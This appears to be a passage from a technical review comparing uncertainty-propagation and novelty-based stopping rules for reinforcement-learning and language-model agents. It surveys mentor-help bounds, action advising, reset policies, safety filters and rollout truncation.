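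Their agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the most similar past input for which *the mentor chose that same action*, and asks for help if that input is too far from the current one. This differs from counting visits. The delivery robot may have stood at step 9 a thousand times, but if the mentor has always turned back there, it has no similar case of the mentor going through the door. If it now proposes to go through, it will ask for help with one step to spare. The robot doesn't need to predict what lies beyond the door because the mentor already took that into account when choosing.

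The proof requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar input raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The paper calls this *local generalisation*. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes, or a finite VC dimension, a looser measure of complexity. In the VC case, the inputs must also not be too concentrated. Under these conditions, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of asking for help go to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

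Without a learnable class, local generalisation isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections, where the correct action in each is unrelated to the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, a million rounds, L = 1, and the agent asks only 100 times. It has to guess in at least 900 sections, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.00025, so over 450,000 wrong guesses the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to about e^−112. A mentor who knew the correct action in each section would have run no risk.

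*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks where actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts where the agent started and makes a separate run. If the comparison began from wherever the agent ended up, a robot trapped behind a one-way door would count as successful as long as it made the best of its situation.

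Similar states must now also lead to similar next states when the agent copies the mentor's action. The total loss of reward is then at most T + 1 times the bound on the extra catastrophe risk, where T is the number of steps. Since that risk shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step goes to 0.

The mentor must be available at every step, and the agent must see the full state and measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare measuring distances perfectly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The number of requests can also be very large. Over T steps, it grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) when n numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps would involve about 32,000 requests for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10.

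Without a mentor, a cautious agent can only decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that this can work when inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. But if every input is far from familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting would be beneficial.

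## What do experiments show about stopping on propagated uncertainty rather than novelty?

No published experiment seems to compare a stopping rule based on an uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) with one based on one-step novelty. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the UBE with a count-based bonus, but only as a guide to exploration. Zanger and colleagues tested agents that could refuse a task, but only before their first step. The nearest evidence comes from agents that ask for advice, turn back, override unsafe actions or cut short an imagined run.

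### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

Replacing a novelty score with a UBE makes two changes at once. It converts unfamiliarity into units of value, and it adds the uncertainty of later steps. A fair experiment would test the changes separately, with four triggers:

| Local score | Current step only | Later steps included |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | One-step novelty | Propagated novelty |
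| Uncertainty in units of value | Zhou's local term | UBE |

All four agents would need the same policy, data and response to an alarm. If the triggers in the right-hand column did better in both rows, the gain would come from looking ahead. If those in the bottom row did better in both columns, the gain would come from a better local score.

The triggers should also interrupt harmless runs equally often. An agent that stops at its first step never fails, so a low failure rate alone doesn't show that a trigger is good. Two triggers with the same false-alarm rate per step can still interrupt very different shares of runs. Suppose each goes off on 1% of harmless steps, and a run has 100 steps. A trigger whose alarms are independent interrupts about 63% of harmless runs, while one whose alarms all fall within the same few runs may interrupt only 1%. Propagated uncertainty changes slowly along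 a run, so its false alarms are likely to cluster in this way.

Where help is limited, the agents should use the same amount of it, not just have the same limit. The results should also include unfinished tasks and whether each alarm came while the agent could still turn back. Small experiments won't settle which trigger prevents more failures, because detecting a difference between preventing 70% and 80% of them takes about 290 hazardous runs per trigger at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

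### Students that ask a teacher

In *action advising*, a learning agent (the student) can ask a teacher which action to take, up to a fixed number of times. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) proposed a student that asks when its value estimates disagree. Its network has several output heads, each with its own Q-value for every action. The student calculates the variance across heads for each action, averages these variances, and asks for advice when the average exceeds 0.11 in a small grid world or 0.1 in the Atari game Pong.

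Each head learns from its own estimate for the next state, so disagreement between heads can include uncertainty propagated from later steps. But the score averages over all actions, giving equal weight to those the student would never choose, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the student's plan.

This student did better than students that never asked for advice, asked at random, or got advice wherever the teacher's Q-values differed widely between the best and worst actions. Timing requests by uncertainty therefore helped, but none of these baselines used novelty. The experiment also didn't include a version without the look-ahead, which Da Silva and colleagues could have created by training all the heads on one shared target.

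*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compared value uncertainty with novelty. All the students were DQN agents of the same design. One asked for advice with probability proportional to the variance of its best action's Q-value, and another with probability proportional to the prediction error from random network distillation (RND).

The Q-value variance came from learned noise on the weights of the network's last layer. The student calculated it from the current state's features, without a recursion over later steps, so the experiment tests a different local score more than it tests looking ahead.

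The students trained for 1.5 million steps on each of five simplified Atari games. The table shows their average scores relative to a student that asked at every step until its budget ran out. "Learning" is the area under the score curve over all of training.

| When the student asked | Final score, budget 50,000 | Final score, budget 250,000 | Learning, budget 50,000 | Learning, budget 250,000 |
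|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| Value uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| State novel | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| Advice novel | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

State novelty did better than value uncertainty with the smaller budget but worse with the larger one. The small difference in final score at the larger budget depends heavily on one game, Breakout, where value uncertainty scored 102 and novelty scored 89. In Space Invaders, the student that used novelty led 125 to 114. With the larger budget, asking at random gave a better final score than either method.

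The students had the same limits on advice but used different amounts. Ilhan and colleagues tuned the thresholds for each game under the smaller limit, then kept them for the larger one. The student that used value uncertainty usually used its advice more slowly. This could have helped it, because too much advice slowed learning by leaving the student less practice with its own policy. The best thresholds varied 25-fold between games for value uncertainty and 40-fold for novelty, so neither score had a threshold that a designer could reuse across games.

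The last row of the table is the method Ilhan and colleagues proposed. It also uses RND, but trains the predictor only on states where the student has received advice, so a state stays novel until the teacher has helped with it or a similar one.

In a grid-world test, the teacher became available only after 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps. By then the students had settled on poor policies, and the states they visited were no longer novel to their networks. The student that relied on advice novelty learned from the teacher, but those that relied on value uncertainty or state novelty did not. A UBE could have the same weakness as value uncertainty, because an agent can be certain about the value of a bad plan. Advice novelty avoids this problem without looking ahead, much like the trigger of Plaut and colleagues, which compares the current input with those where the mentor chose the same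 action.

Later studies of action advising also changed what the student measures. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir and Das (2022) have the student build a model of the teacher and ask for advice only when both the student and this model are uncertain. They report that this may improve learning in several Atari games. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the hand-tuned threshold with one that adapts to recent distances between states.

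### Turning back before it is too late

Advice helps a student learn faster, but we can learn little from that about whether an alarm comes in time. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) studied agents that could get stuck. They trained one policy to do a task and another to return the agent to its starting position. Before each action, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead.

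If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the Q-value is roughly the probability of getting back. At step 9, the delivery robot's Q-value would be high for turning round and close to 0 for going through the one-way door.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of times a human had to reset the agent by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested two simulated robots: an arm that could push a puck out of reach and a running robot that could fall off a cliff. The arm eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many human resets. The running robot needed about a tenth as many resets as in ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward.

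Ordinary training used a human reset after every episode, so part of the reduction in human resets came from having a policy that could reset the agent. The tests with different thresholds are better evidence that the early aborts helped. In both simulations, lowering the threshold led to more human resets.

These results support predicting whether the agent can return, which is different from predicting its future uncertainty. A robot that is certain a door will lock behind it still has a reset value of 0.

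Eysenbach and colleagues represented uncertainty with an ensemble of reset value estimates. Suppose three networks estimate the chance of a successful reset at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. Under an "optimistic" rule, the agent aborts only if every estimate is below the threshold, so it continues. Under a "realist" rule, it uses the mean of 0.5 and also continues. Under a "pessimistic" rule, one low estimate is enough, so it aborts. They expected pessimism to prevent more human resets but also to limit exploration. All three rules use values that predict future outcomes, so comparing them tests how cautious to be about a forecast, but can't show whether the forecast is a better basis for stopping than novelty.

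### Filters that override unsafe actions

Seo and colleagues combined both ideas in the safety filter described earlier, which looks ahead and counts unfamiliar transitions as failures. They trained five or ten small networks to predict the next state of a learned world model. They scored each transition's unfamiliarity by how much these predictions disagreed, after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts.

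In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starts with the same task policy.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
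| Known failures and raw variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third, but the filter also overrode five times as many actions and left more tasks unfinished. A stricter margin on a filter for known failures would also make it intervene more often, and might prevent some of the same failures. The version with the raw variance had the fewest failures, partly because it prevented the arm from finishing its tasks.

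In one comparison by Seo and colleagues, two filters intervened at almost the same rate. The blocks varied in size, weight and friction, and the task policy was a different one, trained by imitation. A filter trained only on successful runs overrode 23% of actions and had a failure rate of 53%. The full filter overrode 22% and had a failure rate of 31%, but it left 31% of tasks unfinished, compared with 18% for the other filter. Both filters looked ahead and used uncertainty, but the full filter had twice as many training runs, including failures. The lower failure rate is therefore evidence for learning from known failures, not for propagating uncertainty.

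The experiments contain no version that would isolate the benefit of propagating uncertainty. In operation, the full filter overrides an action if either of two tests fails:

- the uncertainty of the proposed action itself is above the threshold;
- the safety value of the predicted next state is too low.

The test of the proposed action considers uncertainty only at the current step. Seo and colleagues don't report how many interventions each test triggered. A direct comparison would keep both tests but train the safety value on known failures alone, so that uncertainty counted only at the current step. If this simpler filter prevented as many failures at the same rate of intervention, propagating the uncertainty would have added nothing.

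#### Different local scores with the same look-ahead

A simpler experiment does isolate the effect of the local score, because the researchers changed only the measure of unfamiliarity and kept the recursion the same. A simulated car had to avoid a danger zone that never appeared in its 1,000 training runs. The researchers knew the car's dynamics exactly, so they could calculate which states were truly safe.

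The car stayed safe in 97% of test runs with their own score and in 94% with the raw variance of the ensemble's predictions. It stayed safe in only 64% with a score for how common the predicted *state* was in the training data, and in 77% with a score for the combination of state and action. The poor result for states alone fits the problem described earlier, in which a world model predicts a familiar state after an impossible transition, and looking ahead doesn't compensate for a local score that misses this hazard.

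The threshold mattered just as much. At the calibrated threshold, the filter wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made it accept 56% of unsafe states, and lowering it by 0.3 made it reject 15% of safe ones. Comparing two triggers at one threshold each could therefore favour either trigger, depending on the thresholds chosen. Plotting missed hazards against false alarms over a range of thresholds would be more informative.

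#### More data, harder starts

Seo and colleagues also varied how much experience the car had with a circular obstacle. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. With 1,000 expert runs that always avoided danger and no random runs, the filter for known failures scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and the filter with uncertainty scored 0.84. With 500 random runs added, both scored 0.97, so uncertainty helped only when the training data covered the danger poorly.

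The uncertainty term helped only in difficult situations. With 50 random runs, the car stayed safe from 98% of all safe starting positions without the term and 97% with it. Most of those positions were easy, so the average doesn't show the benefit. In 181 cases where the car started out facing the obstacle, it stayed safe in 63% without the term and 82% with it.

On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a tower of wooden blocks without a filter. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with the full filter. The researchers had given the filter for known failures a stricter margin to make the comparison fairer, but the full filter still intervened more than twice as often. Because all 50 sequences were unsafe, the test can't measure how often either filter would interrupt a safe one.

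#### A penalty or a limit?

An alternative is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each step, which also propagates uncertainty through the Q-values. Seo and colleagues trained a policy this way for the block task, and it failed in 63% of runs with normal blocks and 95% with the varied ones. When they added their filter to the same policy, failures fell to 26% with normal blocks and 36% with varied ones, but unfinished runs rose from 1% to 33% and from 0% to 23%, respectively.

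A large reward can outweigh a soft penalty but not the filter's limit. That may explain the difference, but the second agent had both the penalty and the filter, and the filter also used information about labelled failures. The result shows that penalising uncertainty was not enough for safety on this task, but not that a sum over future steps is worse than a minimum in general.

The filter looks ahead to determine when to override the robot's action, but it uses a one-step uncertainty score to determine when to stop the robot and call a human. The robot halts when the filter would override its action but the fallback action is also too uncertain. In a demonstration with the block tower, the robot kept working after the target block changed colour and halted when the images were very different from its training data.

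### Cutting short imagined runs

An agent can also stop a run that exists only in its model. Many agents train partly on such runs, and small prediction errors can build up until the imagined states no longer resemble reality. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called Infoprop, which ends a run when either the error at one step or the total error so far is too large.

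Infoprop measures error as lost information, in bits. After each imagined step, it calculates how uncertain the agent should still be about the true next state, given the model's prediction. Suppose the limit is 2 bits for a single step and 20 bits for the whole run. If each step loses 0.5 bits, the single-step limit never ends the run, but the whole-run limit ends it at step 41, when the total reaches 20.5 bits.

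Both limits are computed from the model's errors on real data. The one-step limit is the 99th percentile of those errors, and the limit on the total is 100 times the 1st percentile. A run can therefore last about 100 steps if the model stays as accurate as it is on its best 1% of predictions.

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared Infoprop with MACURA, an earlier method with a one-step rule. On four simulated robots, agents trained with Infoprop learned as well as or better than those trained with MACURA, and their imagined runs were longer on three of the four. When both methods could imagine up to 100 steps on a one-legged hopper, MACURA's states drifted away from realistic ones over long runs, while Infoprop's stayed close.

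But Infoprop also generates its runs differently. MACURA picks one of several models at random for each step, which adds the disagreement between models to the imagined motion. Infoprop estimates that disagreement and removes most of its effect, so its runs might have stayed realistic even with a one-step rule. Testing this would have required generating runs with Infoprop and removing only the limit on total uncertainty.

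Frauenknecht and colleagues did vary the one-step limit. On the hopper, tightening it from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the best imagined data but made learning unstable, while loosening it to the 99.99th made learning steadier. They suspect that the agent overfitted to the cleaner data, and a standard method of stabilising the networks fixed the instability. An agent's final reward is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a stopping rule detects error.

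Infoprop totals the error from steps already taken, whereas a UBE covers the uncertainty of steps still to come. At the lift, the delivery robot has accumulated no error, so a rule like Infoprop's would give no warning about the untried door. An agent could run the model forward from the lift and count the steps until the total reaches its limit, but this experiment didn't test using that count to decide when to stop acting.

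### Language-model agents

Work on language-model agents also mostly accumulates uncertainty from past steps. Suppose an agent reads "3/4" in an email, guesses that it means 3 April, and is 60% sure. It then books a flight for 3 April and is 98% sure that the booking matches the date. Checking only the last step would show 2% uncertainty, but the chance that the whole task is right is only about 59%.

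*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* identifies two opposing errors in the obvious way to combine steps, which is to multiply their confidences. If an agent is 95% confident at each of ten independent steps but is right only 90% of the time, the product is 60% when it should be 35%. If success at one step makes success at the next more likely, the product is too low. If all ten steps succeeded or failed together, the true figure would be 90%. A designer therefore can't tell from the product alone whether an alarm will come too early or too late.

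Two recent methods, SAUP and UProp, are designed to combine uncertainty across steps better. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a 2026 survey, describes SAUP as giving more weight to uncertainty at steps that matter more in context, and UProp as separating the current step's uncertainty from what it inherits from earlier steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that use only the final step. AUROC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one.

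This is the clearest evidence here that accumulating uncertainty can beat a one-step score. But 20% is the best case, and the comparison is with the final step, when the run is already over. It therefore supports checking an answer before delivering it more than it supports stopping before an irreversible action. AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show which method would catch more failures at the low false-alarm rate a user would tolerate.

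Other work concerns what an agent should pass on about its uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that most methods estimate the uncertainty of a run but lose it when one step or agent hands its result to the next. It proposes attaching to the result a representation taken from the model's internal state. *LProp* (2026) adds that a single score isn't enough for later revision, because it leaves out the alternatives. In the flight example, "60% sure" is less useful to the booking step than "3 April or 4 March". A simpler method is to write the confidence and the reason for it into the agent's history. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* calls this practical because it needs no extra calls to the model.

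*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) comes closest to a real handover decision. A small local model proposes each action, and a separate rule decides whether to carry it out, check it locally or pass the step to a larger model in the cloud. The designers set the rule's thresholds on validation data to stay within a chosen budget for cloud calls or risk, whereas most of the other comparisons don't fix a budget first. The rule scores the action proposed at the current step, so a researcher could add uncertainty from earlier steps and measure whether the agent completes more tasks with the same number of cloud calls.
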